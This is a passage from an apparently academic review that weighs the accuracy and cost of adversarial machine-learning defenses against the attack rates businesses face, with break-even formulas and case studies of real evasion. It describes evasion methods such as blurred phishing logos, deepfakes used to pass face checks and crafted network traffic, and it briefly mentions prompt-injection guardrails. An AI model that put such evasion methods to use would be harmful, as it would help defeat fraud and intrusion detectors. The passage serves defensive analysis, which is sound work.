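These averages include models from as early as 2018, so they probably overstate the accuracy a team would lose with the best current methods. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. However, some of the undefended ImageNet scores come from an old training recipe, and a better one would widen the gap. One robust ImageNet model beat its undefended match by 0.39 points, although Bunzel describes the gap as "universally negative". This exception is more likely due to a weak match than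 to a defense that improves accuracy.

The tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy is also much harder to see across different architectures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested several RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One model had 75.0% clean and 53.6% robust accuracy, while another with more parameters had 69.6% and 42.4%. A team with an outdated architecture could recover some of the accuracy lost to a defense by switching to a better one, although the new architecture would probably have even higher clean accuracy without the defense.

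A loss of eight points of accuracy would rule out the defense for many businesses. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept losing two points in exchange for protection but find a model that had lost ten unusable. The interviewee who said a bank would refuse a less accurate model therefore had a legitimate concern, at least if the loss on financial data is similar to the loss on images.

### What larger models and synthetic data have achieved

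Robust models have improved a lot since Madry and colleagues' 2018 model. By late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had reached 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was almost 22 points higher than the 2018 model's, and that of the current best model, from 2024, is about eight points higher still.

Much of the later progress came from training on synthetic images generated by another model. A 2020 model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 original training images has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. A 2023 model with the same architecture, which used 50 million synthetic images, has 93.25% and 70.69%. Improvements in the training method may account for some of the gain.

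The returns then diminish. The current best model is larger and used 300 million synthetic images, six times as many, but gained only another 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 of robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, which would keep 25,000 of the chips used to train large AI models busy for about 3,000 years. They conclude that further progress requires better algorithms and architectures.

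On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' model beat the previous best model they list by 5.0 points in clean accuracy and 11.4 points in robust accuracy, using about 12 times the computation. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is slightly higher than the median undefended model's, but the best undefended model reaches 91.0%. With a very large amount of computation, then, a robust model can be as accurate as a typical undefended one, but the same computation would probably produce an even more accurate model without the defense. Training on this scale takes thousands of days of processor time, which is realistic for a large technology company but not for a firm of 200 people.

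### The price of a guarantee

A certified defense lowers accuracy more than the empirical ones above. RobustBench includes one provably robust CIFAR-10 model from 2020, which has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robustness guarantee that covers 32.24% of the test images. Certified training has improved since then, but at the time it cut the model's accuracy by about half.

Randomized smoothing moves much of the cost from training to use, since a vote over *n* noisy copies takes *n* runs of the model. The number of copies also limits the guarantee, because the system has only that sample to estimate the vote from. Suppose all *n* copies get the same answer. To keep the chance of issuing a false guarantee at or below 0.1%, the system can only claim that the winning answer's true share of the vote is at least

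$$p_{\min}=0.001^{1/n}$$

Putting this into the formula for the guaranteed radius, *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), with σ = 0.5, gives the best results the system could hope for:

| Copies per answer | Vote share it can claim | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 multiplies the computation by ten and widens the radius by only 30%. If the bank scored a million payments a day with 1,000 copies of each, it would have to run its model a billion times daily. It could run the copies in parallel to limit the delay at the till, but it would still have to pay for the computation. This might be affordable for a fraud model that takes a fraction of a millisecond, but not for a large language model. The bank could use far fewer copies if it wanted only the majority answer, without a guarantee for each payment.

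### What private training costs

Differentially private training has no single price in accuracy, because the loss depends on the privacy budget and on the amount of data. If *C* is the limit on each record's contribution to an update, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation *zC*, then the noise in the average over a batch of *B* records is

$$\frac{zC}{B}$$

An organisation with twice as much data can double its batches, keep the same level of privacy and halve this noise. A bank with millions of payments would therefore lose less accuracy than a clinic with 500 patients. The program also has to calculate and limit each record's contribution separately, which takes extra time and memory.

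Differential privacy reduces accuracy most on rare patterns. By definition, changing five records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>5ε</sup>. Suppose the bank chooses a strict ε of 0.1, and a new kind of fraud appears in five of its training payments. If the model had a 1% chance of learning to flag that pattern without those five payments, it has at most a 1.65% chance with them. New and rare patterns are among the most valuable for a fraud team to learn. At ε = 2, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, so the definition no longer prevents the model from learning the pattern, but it protects the five customers much less.

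Raff and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the drawbacks of private training may be too great, but they add that it has had many successful uses in practice. Private training is probably most practical for models that learn broad patterns from many people's data, such as a model that forecasts average spending by region.

### Guardrails: delay and false alarms

Guardrails don't change the language model, so they don't lower its accuracy on the requests they let through. But they add computation and delay, and they block some legitimate requests. If a checking model is a tenth of the size of the bank's email assistant and reads the same text, it adds roughly a tenth to the computation. Checking the incoming email doesn't have to add any delay, because the assistant can start drafting while the check runs. But the bank can't send the reply until the output check is finished. A one-second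 delay hardly matters for email, though it would annoy people in a spoken conversation.

False alarms can matter more because attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and ten of them contain a prompt injection. A guardrail that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless emails would block about 100 harmless customer emails a day. More than 90% of the emails it blocked would be harmless, and someone would have to read them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the guardrail would block only about ten harmless emails a day.

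These rates are invented, but the calculation applies to any guardrail. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many requests the guardrail will see, how many will be attacks and how much harm it does to block a legitimate one. The buyer can measure false alarms by running the guardrail on a month of its own past emails. Measuring how many attacks the guardrail would miss is harder, because a real attacker can keep rewriting an email until it gets through.

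### Defenses that failed against better attacks

Many published defenses have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Some defenses rely on gradient masking, which stops an attacker from calculating which small change to an input would raise the loss, without making the model any better at classifying the changed input. An attacker can get around this by approximating the gradient, by searching with queries alone, or by preparing the attack on a similar undefended model.

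Four defenses published in 2019 and 2020 have between 0% and 1.35% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which is about the same as no defense. Two of them appeared at leading conferences. AutoAttack was enough to defeat these four, although nobody had tailored it to them. Other defenses did better against AutoAttack but lost ground when researchers tried something else:

| Defense | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
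|---|---|---|
| *k*-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, added to the current best model (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The second case is the most worrying for a buyer. Its developers added a component to an existing robust model, and the result scored 71.28%. Researchers then attacked the new model with adversarial examples prepared on the original, and its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%. The original appears to be a model that RobustBench lists at 66.56%, so the addition had made it slightly easier to attack. MeanSparse has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The current best model has 73.71% robust accuracy without MeanSparse, but only 73.10% with it under a better attack. The ImageNet leader in Bunzel's study also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be too high.

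A defense reduces accuracy and requires extra computation from the first day, but its protection may disappear as soon as someone finds a better attack. The budget for a defense should therefore include testing it again whenever new attacks appear. RobustBench describes adaptive tests as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so a company needs an expert who can study its particular defense and try to break it. Few of the practitioners in the interviews knew such an expert.

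Adversarial training has a better record. Madry and colleagues' model still classifies 44% of attacked images correctly under a test that researchers developed two years later. This protection is limited, but a sensible buyer would give the result more weight than a higher score for a newer method that nobody outside the original team has tried to break.

### How far image results apply to other models

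Most of the practitioners in the interviews worked with sales figures, property prices, text or payments. The image benchmarks show that defenses would probably make their models less accurate, but are a poor guide to how much. Even among images, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points, depending on the number of categories and the limit on the attack, and the loss for a fraud model could easily fall outside that range.

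The loss may be smaller on tables of payments than on images. The attacker in the image tests can change every pixel, but a thief can't change the card's history or the country where the bank issued it. If the bank's adversarial training altered only the details a thief controls, the model could keep using everything else. But the loss could instead be larger if many of the most useful clues to fraud are ones a thief can fake. The bank may also struggle to copy the biggest improvement on images, since synthetic payments would have to imitate fraud it hasn't seen yet.

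Overall accuracy can hide the harm a defense does when one answer is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate. A defense that missed a few more frauds would therefore barely change the accuracy. If a defense wrongly declined an extra 0.5% of a million honest payments, it would annoy 5,000 customers. A bank would need to measure missed frauds and wrongly declined payments separately, before and after adding the defense.

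elShehaby and Matrawy's study of network intrusions is closer to this kind of data. They tested about 2,200 combinations of model design, attack and attack strength on traffic records with up to 123 features. Deeper networks were easier to fool, and so in general were networks with more features. Their best undefended model had one hidden layer and 30 features. Under the strongest attack, fewer than 30% of the altered records fooled it, compared with more than half for deeper models with adversarial training. It also had an F1 score of about 0.995 on ordinary traffic and took eight seconds to train. If this held up, a small team could get a more robust model by simplifying it, with no defense to pay for.

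The comparison isn't a fair test of adversarial training, though. The defended models were deeper and used all the features, and the study doesn't show what adversarial training would have done for the small model. elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute part of the small model's resistance to gradient masking, which adaptive attackers have learned to get around, and they tried no adaptive attack. Their result supports removing features that a model doesn't need, which also makes training faster, but it's not yet good evidence that the simpler model would stop a determined attacker.

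Text and forecasts are even further from the benchmarks. A word can't be changed by 3%, and replacing it may change what the sentence means, so a team has to decide which rewordings count as the same input before it can measure robust accuracy. A sales forecast is a number that is rarely exactly right, so the team could lose precision. If a defense raised the average error from 8% to 9%, a shop might order slightly too much stock each month. P03, the interviewee who forecasts sales, would learn little about that loss from an image-classification leaderboard.

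## Cost-benefit models: when a defense is worth its price

Whether an eight-point loss of accuracy is too much depends on what attacks would cost without the defense. Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to compare the two for evasion attacks by calculating the largest accuracy loss at which a robust model is still worth having.

### The break-even loss

Let *A* be the clean accuracy of the ordinary model and *p* the share of its predictions that attackers target. The robust model has clean accuracy *A* − *z*, so *z* is the accuracy a team gives up. An error on an ordinary input costs *c*<sub>n</sub> on average, and an error on an attacked input costs *c*<sub>a</sub>. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and their equation treats the robust model as equally accurate on attacked and ordinary inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models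 are equally expensive when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z)$$

Cancelling what the two sides share leaves

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes cost on everything else. If *r* = *c*<sub>a</sub>/*c*<sub>n</sub> is the number of times more expensive an attacked error is, the break-even loss is

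$$z^*=\frac{prA}{1-p+pr}$$

(The simplified equation printed in the paper seems to have lost a *z* from one term, so it's safer to start from the full one. The paper's result for *r* = 1, *z*\* = *pA*, is correct.)

The formula is easier to read as *A* multiplied by the attacked inputs' share of everything the model's errors could cost. Suppose the bank's fraud model is 95% accurate:

| Share of payments attacked | Cost of an attacked error, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even loss of accuracy |
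|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |
| 1% | 100 | 48 points |

The first two rows are almost the same because rare, expensive attacks and common, cheap ones put the same amount of money at risk. In the third row, attacked payments account for about half of the money at risk, so the bank should accept almost any loss of accuracy. So a bank that is unsure whether attackers target one payment in 100 or one in 10,000 can't tell whether to refuse a one-point loss of accuracy or accept a forty-point one.

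### When the defense only partly works

No existing defense makes a model as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues don't calculate what happens without that assumption, but it takes only one change to their equation. If the robust model has robust accuracy *R*, it saves *c*<sub>a</sub>*pR* on attacks, and the break-even loss becomes

$$z^*=\frac{rpR}{1-p}$$

With *R* = 0.7, a 1% attack rate and equal costs, the break-even loss of clean accuracy falls from 0.95 points to 0.71. With *r* = 100, any defense with 70% robust accuracy is worth its loss of clean accuracy. The formula gives a break-even loss of 71 points, which would leave clean accuracy at 24%, and a model with 70% robust accuracy can't have clean accuracy that low.

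Solving the formula for *r* gives the minimum value at which a particular defense is worth using. If a defense has 70% robust accuracy and loses eight points of clean accuracy, roughly the average loss on the image benchmarks, an attacked error has to cost at least 11 times as much as an ordinary one when attackers target 1% of inputs. The minimum rises to about 114 times at 0.1% and about 1,140 times at 0.01%.

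Even this version may overstate the defense's benefit, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If only a third of attacks would have worked without the defense, and the defense stops 70% of those, the 0.71 points shrink to 0.24.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, reached a similar rule from published accuracy figures. They found that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model is worth using over the undefended version only if attackers alter more than about 17% of all inputs. For "free" adversarial training, the threshold was about 10%. Few businesses face attack rates that high. But the calculation assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error on an attacked input costs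 100 times as much as other errors, the 17% threshold drops to about 0.2%.

Training adds a further cost. If the defense costs an extra *d* per prediction, the break-even loss is

$$z^*=\frac{rpR-d/c_n}{1-p}$$

Suppose that an ordinary error costs the bank $10, an attacked error costs $1,000, and thieves disguise one payment in 10,000. Ignoring training costs, the bank could give up 0.70 points of accuracy before the defense lost it money. Spending $700 a month on extra computing for a model that scores a million payments a month lowers this limit only to 0.69 points. Adding a specialist at $20,000 a month lowers it to 0.49. A firm with the same costs but only 10,000 payments a month would spend over $2 per payment, and no defense would be worth buying even if it didn't reduce accuracy. Small firms can therefore have a good reason to go without a defense, even if they know about the attacks.

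### Changing the system instead of the model

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models. They combine three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge and consider only two of the nine combinations realistic. Both are evasion attacks by someone who doesn't know everything about the model. The researchers put the probability of poisoning at about zero. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study feared poisoning most.

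They are also wrong to argue that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that it would then be too inaccurate to be useful. Their equation implies the opposite, because the break-even loss rises with *A*.

Raff and colleagues' better argument is that a company can often reduce attacks by changing the system around the model, without giving up any accuracy. For example, researchers have made a sound that, when played during a call, causes a voice-recognition system to accept the wrong speaker. Raff and colleagues suggest accepting calls only from devices the customer has registered. An attacker would then have to obtain or imitate a registered device as well as fool the model.

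For poisoning, Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label. If anyone later alters either, the signature no longer matches, and the team can restore an earlier copy of the data. This would have stopped someone inside the bank from relabelling old payments, but not the criminals who planted payments of 41.17, because those payments were already in the data when it arrived. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still tamper with data before anyone signs it.

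Such changes create problems, such as for customers who lose their phones, but they can be much cheaper than a robust model. They also reduce the benefit of a robust model. If registration cuts the share of attacked calls by 90%, the break-even loss also falls by about 90%.

Raff and colleagues recommend work on robust models for governments and their suppliers, companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and targets that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks. They also recommend it where attackers can take the model apart, as with antivirus software that anyone can install. They advise even these organisations to begin with a risk assessment and defend the models at highest risk. For everyone else, they recommend including robustness in the long-term plan, because attacking the model may become the easiest way in once a company has closed the easier ones.

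So the bank in these examples is among the minority that should seriously consider robust models, while a shop that forecasts its sales probably isn't.

### Nobody knows the attack rate

A company needs a value for *p* to use any of these formulas, and most companies have no way to estimate it. None of Mink and colleagues' 21 interviewees monitored a deployed model for attacks. A team that sets *p* to zero because it has never noticed an attack will always conclude that it needs no defense.

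Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions thoroughly, which at least puts a ceiling on *p*. If a team checks *n* predictions and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean checks, the bank could say that thieves disguise fewer than 0.1% of payments. With *r* = 100 and *R* = 0.7, an attack rate of 0.1% would still justify a loss of seven points. To lower the upper limit to 0.01%, and the justified loss to 0.7 points, the bank would have to check about 30,000 payments, and its checkers would have to recognise any attack they saw.

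The audit is still worth doing. If errors caused by attacks cost a firm no more than ordinary errors, it could stop after the first 3,000 checks, because even an attack rate of 0.1% would justify losing only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

### Attackers respond to the defense

The break-even model treats *p* as fixed, but attackers choose how often to attack. Samsinger and colleagues model this choice as a game. In their model, an attack is worth trying if its chance of success is higher than

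$$\mu=\frac{\text{cost of an attempt}+\text{penalty for failing}}{\text{reward for success}+\text{penalty for failing}}$$

Suppose a thief pays $10 for each stolen card, gains $500 from a payment that gets through, and loses nothing more if it fails. Then μ is 2%, so he profits if more than 2% of his attempts succeed. A model with 70% robust accuracy would still let 30% through, and he would continue. To deter him through robustness alone, the bank would need robust accuracy above 98%, which is far higher than any result on the image benchmarks.

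The bank could also make failure more expensive for the thief. If each failed attempt cost him another $200, perhaps because he lost an account he had spent weeks setting up, μ would rise to 30%, and the same 70% robust accuracy would be just enough to make his attempts unprofitable. A simple comparison between a robust model and ordinary security measures would miss this reason to combine them.

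Samsinger and colleagues expect attackers to target every input they control when attempts cost almost nothing. Last year's attack rate is then a poor guide, since it may be low only because nobody has yet found a way to profit from the model. But the defender may still do better with the more accurate, undefended model if attackers control only 1% of inputs, which Samsinger and colleagues consider realistic.

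### Costs that fall on customers

So far the calculation has included only the company's own losses. Suppose an ordinary error by an email provider's phishing filter, such as filing a newsletter as spam, costs the provider $1. A disguised phishing email that gets through also costs the provider $1, but it costs the recipient another $99. If attackers disguise 0.1% of emails and the defense has 70% robust accuracy, the provider should give up at most 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary email. When recipients' costs are included, the break-even loss is 7.0 points.

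When a provider rejects a defense that lowers accuracy by three points, it has calculated correctly, but its customers are worse off. Explaining adversarial examples to its staff wouldn't change the decision, but making the provider compensate customers might, because that would bring its own value of *r* closer to the total.

### A ceiling on security spending

In 2002, the economists Gordon and Loeb published a more general model of how much to spend on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains how a company might apply it. Let *v* be the probability of a breach with no further spending, *L* the loss it would cause, and *S*(*m*) the probability of a breach after spending *m*. The company should choose *m* to minimise *S*(*m*)*L* + *m*. For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best *m* is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

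A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that *S*(*m*) = *ve*<sup>−*am*</sup>. The cost is lowest where the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Writing *u* for *avL*, this gives

$$m^*=\frac{\ln u}{a},\qquad \frac{m^*}{vL}=\frac{\ln u}{u}\le\frac{1}{e}$$

If a company has a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million through attacks on its model, its expected annual loss is $100,000, and it should spend no more than about 37% of that, or $37,000, on defending against them. Under this rule, a defense costing $3 million a year, in the range that P07 suggested, makes sense only for an organisation that expects to lose over $8 million a year without it.

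Gordon and Loeb's limit depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Mathematicians later proved that it holds whenever each extra dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) gives examples that meet Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%.

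Adversarial defenses could easily break the rule, because a partial defense may be useless. If $60,000 of work would remove the whole $100,000 risk and anything less would achieve nothing, the company should spend the $60,000. Willemson also points out that there's no reason to think Gordon and Loeb's formulas describe how risk falls with spending in any real system. None of the studies above has measured this relationship in dollars for adversarial defenses.

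The original model also leaves out attackers' reactions. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who sees the defense and decides how many times to try. In one of its examples, a breach costs the defender 10 units and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and an attempt on the unimproved system succeeds 75% of the time. If 75% were a fixed chance of a breach, as in Gordon and Loeb's model, the defender should spend about 1.7 units. Against an attacker who can keep trying, the defender minimizes total cost by spending about 6.9 units, which cuts the success rate per attempt to just under 10%. The attacker then gives up, because an attempt costs more than it can be expected to earn.

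Smaller improvements can even provoke more attempts, since the attacker has to try harder for the same reward. Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is generally well above what the one-sided model recommends. The 37% limit is therefore a reasonable check on a very expensive proposal, but a poor reason to reject a moderate one. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds harm to outsiders to *L*, which raises the spending limit further.

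### When ignoring advice is rational

People can also be right to ignore security advice without calculating anything. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes this argument about ordinary internet users, whom security experts often call lazy. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in effort, but it helps only those who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack harms a fraction *q* of users each year, each victim suffers harm *H*, and the advice lowers *q* by Δ*q*, it's worth following only if

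$$\text{cost per user}<\Delta q\cdot H$$

Herley applies this to the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing. He estimates that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumes that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, an average of 2.2 minutes per user. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if the advice prevented all phishing, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved. He argues that experts miss this because they compare the effort with the worst case instead of the average and treat users' time as free.

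Suppose a company has 50 models and defending each one takes 80 hours a year, for a total of 4,000 hours. If attackers would otherwise succeed against one model in 100 each year, the company prevents at most one attack every two years. Defending every model then makes sense only if an attack would do at least as much damage as losing 8,000 hours of work, or about four years of one person's time. Defending only the two or three models that someone would profit from fooling could take about a twentieth of the time and prevent most of the harm.

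Herley also observes that US banks usually refunded stolen money, so users had little reason to protect it. This differs from the time calculation, which suggests that the advice was bad for everyone. The refunds show only that users didn't bear the losses. A company whose customers bear the losses from attacks can use the refund argument to explain its behaviour, but hardly to justify it.

Herley's case is also stronger for internet users than for ML practitioners. Users who ignore advice about phishing notice when money disappears from their accounts, and Herley treats their behaviour as a sign that they understand the risks better than the experts do. ML practitioners seldom get that kind of feedback, so they have learned much less from years of ignoring adversarial attacks without noticing any harm. Herley also warns that there is too little data on how often most attacks succeed, and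 says that his paper shouldn't encourage anyone to ignore security advice.

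## Records of real attacks: whether the defenses match the threat

A company that can't measure its own attack rate can still look at attacks on others. When Grosse presented survey results at a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) developed that remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Much of the research on evasion assumes that attackers compute or approximate a model's gradients to find the most effective change to an input. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simpler tactics, and that security practitioners have given adversarial defenses a low priority as a result.

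The second half of that claim fits some practitioners better than others. The security analyst who worried more about phishing had compared the threats. But nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of adversarial machine learning, so the way real attackers behave can't explain why they had no defenses.

### Phishing pages that puzzled a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a deployed phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot websites that imitate a brand to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, and the company's experts had to sort through them by hand.

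The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. In a small subset of the remaining pages, they found tricks that criminals have known for decades. A copy of the case record, PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, counts 147 uses of such tricks. In 79 of them, the criminals blurred, cropped, stretched, replaced or removed the company's logo. In another 41, they restyled or left out the company's name. The rest included patterned backgrounds and disguised login forms.

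These pages are evasion in the ordinary sense, since someone altered an input and a trained model misclassified it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, cites analyses of "real-world adversarial phishing webpages" as evidence that phishing detectors are prone to evasion. Apruzzese also worked on that study. Attackers do target phishing models, but the records contain no attacker who used the methods in the research papers.

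A model adversarially trained to withstand the worst possible change of a given size also withstands a guessed change of that size, but the changes in these attacks can be much larger than the ones defenses are usually tested against. The usual CIFAR-10 test lets an attacker change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Blurring a black letter on a white background can change the pixels at its edge by half their range, which is 16 times as much. Removing the logo takes away what the model was comparing. Even after months of adversarial training at the standard limit, a company would have had no reason to expect its model to recognise these pages. Training on logos that its own staff had blurred and cropped would probably have helped more.

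According to PromptRiskDB, the criminals got past the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detection system still identified the pages as phishing.

This case is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but the way the company picked the pages makes it weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. An attacker who computes gradients is trying to make the model as wrong as possible. If he succeeds, the model may classify his page as harmless with high confidence, and the page never reaches the experts. Even if it did, they might miss a pattern designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, and describe the question as a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that nobody can supply. They call for research on forensics that could tell whether attackers do.

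### The model is one part of a system

The same paper describes Facebook's spam detector. One of the researchers worked at Meta and was well placed to know about it. The detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with large numbers of queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the layers' results and doesn't respond at once, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and only with huge effort.

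Facebook had adopted an adversarial defense by blocking large-scale queries, which protects against black-box evasion and model stealing. This defense could have been missed by a questionnaire that asked only about adversarial training. Few firms could copy Facebook's whole system, because a business with one rented model and no spam team has no earlier layers of defense to rely on.

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Researchers usually judge attacks by the number of queries they need, which favors the winning team, but an attacker whose phishing site will be offline within a week might prefer the faster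 approach.

Apruzzese and colleagues then checked how far research takes such costs into account. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and those counted only expenses. None measured the attacker's working time. Practitioners therefore have very little evidence for judging whether an attack would be worth an attacker's effort.

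One conclusion they draw favours adoption, namely that defenses which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable because such attackers are more common. Researchers often discard a defense once someone who knows exactly how it works has broken it, but it might still stop a phisher who has never heard of it. Few defenses have been tested against such attackers, however, so a buyer would have to guess how much protection a broken defense still offers.

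### Eight allegedly real cases

Raff and colleagues went looking for attacks that had happened outside universities and with malicious intent. They started mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, and added well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They ended up with eight cases and checked each for six faults:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
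- The attack wouldn't give a real attacker what he wanted.
- Measures outside machine learning would largely have prevented it.
- It took place in a purely academic setting.
- Researchers attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice.
- Someone reported it to the company as a vulnerability, and nobody has confirmed that criminals used it.

| Case | Faults |
|---|---|
| Malicious files that passed Cylance's antivirus software | Reported as a vulnerability |
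| Copying a translation service's model | Academic setting, no malice, no use to a real attacker |
| Exposed data and code at a face recognition service | Reported as a vulnerability |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic setting, easier way available, no use to a real attacker |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Reported as a vulnerability, no use to a real attacker |
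| Fraud against a Chinese government tax office | Preventable by other measures |
| Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None |
| A sound that fools speaker verification | Academic setting, preventable by other measures, no use to a real attacker |

Only the tax fraud is a clear case of criminals fooling a model for money. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person) to pass a face recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have prevented much of it. The remedy is sensible, but the crime was still real despite the "fault". The Bing case has no faults, but it hardly counts as an attack on a model, since neither side needed machine learning.

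Some of the other verdicts are too dismissive. Raff and colleagues reason that stealing a translation service would mean repeating the attack for over 5,000 language pairs, so the thief might as well build his own. But a thief might want only translation between English and German, or a copy to practise fooling the original.

The Cylance case is an exception to the paper's general conclusion. Anyone could buy the antivirus software and take it apart to see what it treated as safe. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few viable fixes, and say it was reportedly part of the fix Cylance used. If so, Cylance adopted an adversarial defense after somebody showed it a working attack.

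Their choice of cases also affects the result. They left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and cases without a detailed reference. The first exclusion makes sense in a review of automated attacks, but if Apruzzese and colleagues are right that real attackers work by hand, it removes the cases most likely to be real. The table's total is therefore too low to use as a count of attacks on machine learning.

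Raff and colleagues also explain that criminals have easier options than adversarial attacks. Cheap tools that repackage malware already get it past modern antivirus programs. Criminals could fool the models that hospitals use, but ransomware makes them more money with less effort. This reasoning explains why there are few recorded cases without assuming that anyone has hidden them. It also implies that more cases could appear as companies block the easier methods.

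### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector monitors an organisation's network and raises an alarm when traffic looks malicious. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the attacks adversarial defenses are meant to stop are seldom feasible against these detectors, even though the detectors face real criminals.

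An outside attacker can't see a detector's outputs, so he can't calculate a gradient or run a search that depends on queries. He could change his traffic at random, but that gives inconsistent results. Or he could train a substitute model on similar data and hope that what fools the substitute also fools the target. elShehaby and Matrawy consider methods that need no queries the most practical ones left.

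The attacker also has to produce real traffic that matches his calculation. The model takes a list of features as input, such as the size of the largest packet in a connection, but the attacker can only send packets. If he is sending ten packets of 100 bytes each, he might calculate that the detector would misclassify the connection if the largest packet were 600 bytes and no other feature changed. But adding 500 bytes to one packet also raises the average from 100 to 150 bytes and the total from 1,000 to 1,500. If either is also a feature, the model's input no longer matches the one he calculated. He could shrink the other packets to compensate, but the traffic still has to carry out the attack. An attacker who alters a photograph avoids this problem because he can set each pixel separately.

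Detectors also change, because normal traffic shifts over time and organisations retrain their models on recent data. elShehaby and Matrawy found in experiments that continuous retraining can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even without adversarial training. This is because the attacker prepared the traffic for a model that has since been replaced.

In their study of simpler networks, elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that adversarial training is effective but computationally expensive. But their own networks train in seconds, so practicality is a much stronger reason than overhead for going without the defense in this field.

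Even the practicality argument has gaps. Many organisations buy their intrusion detector, and an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private, as anyone could with Cylance's software. An employee may be able to see the alarms. A patient attacker can also influence what a detector learns if it keeps learning from live traffic, so retraining may protect against evasion while making poisoning easier. The two papers come from the same two researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, although others have also found limits to these attacks.

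### Attacks that did happen

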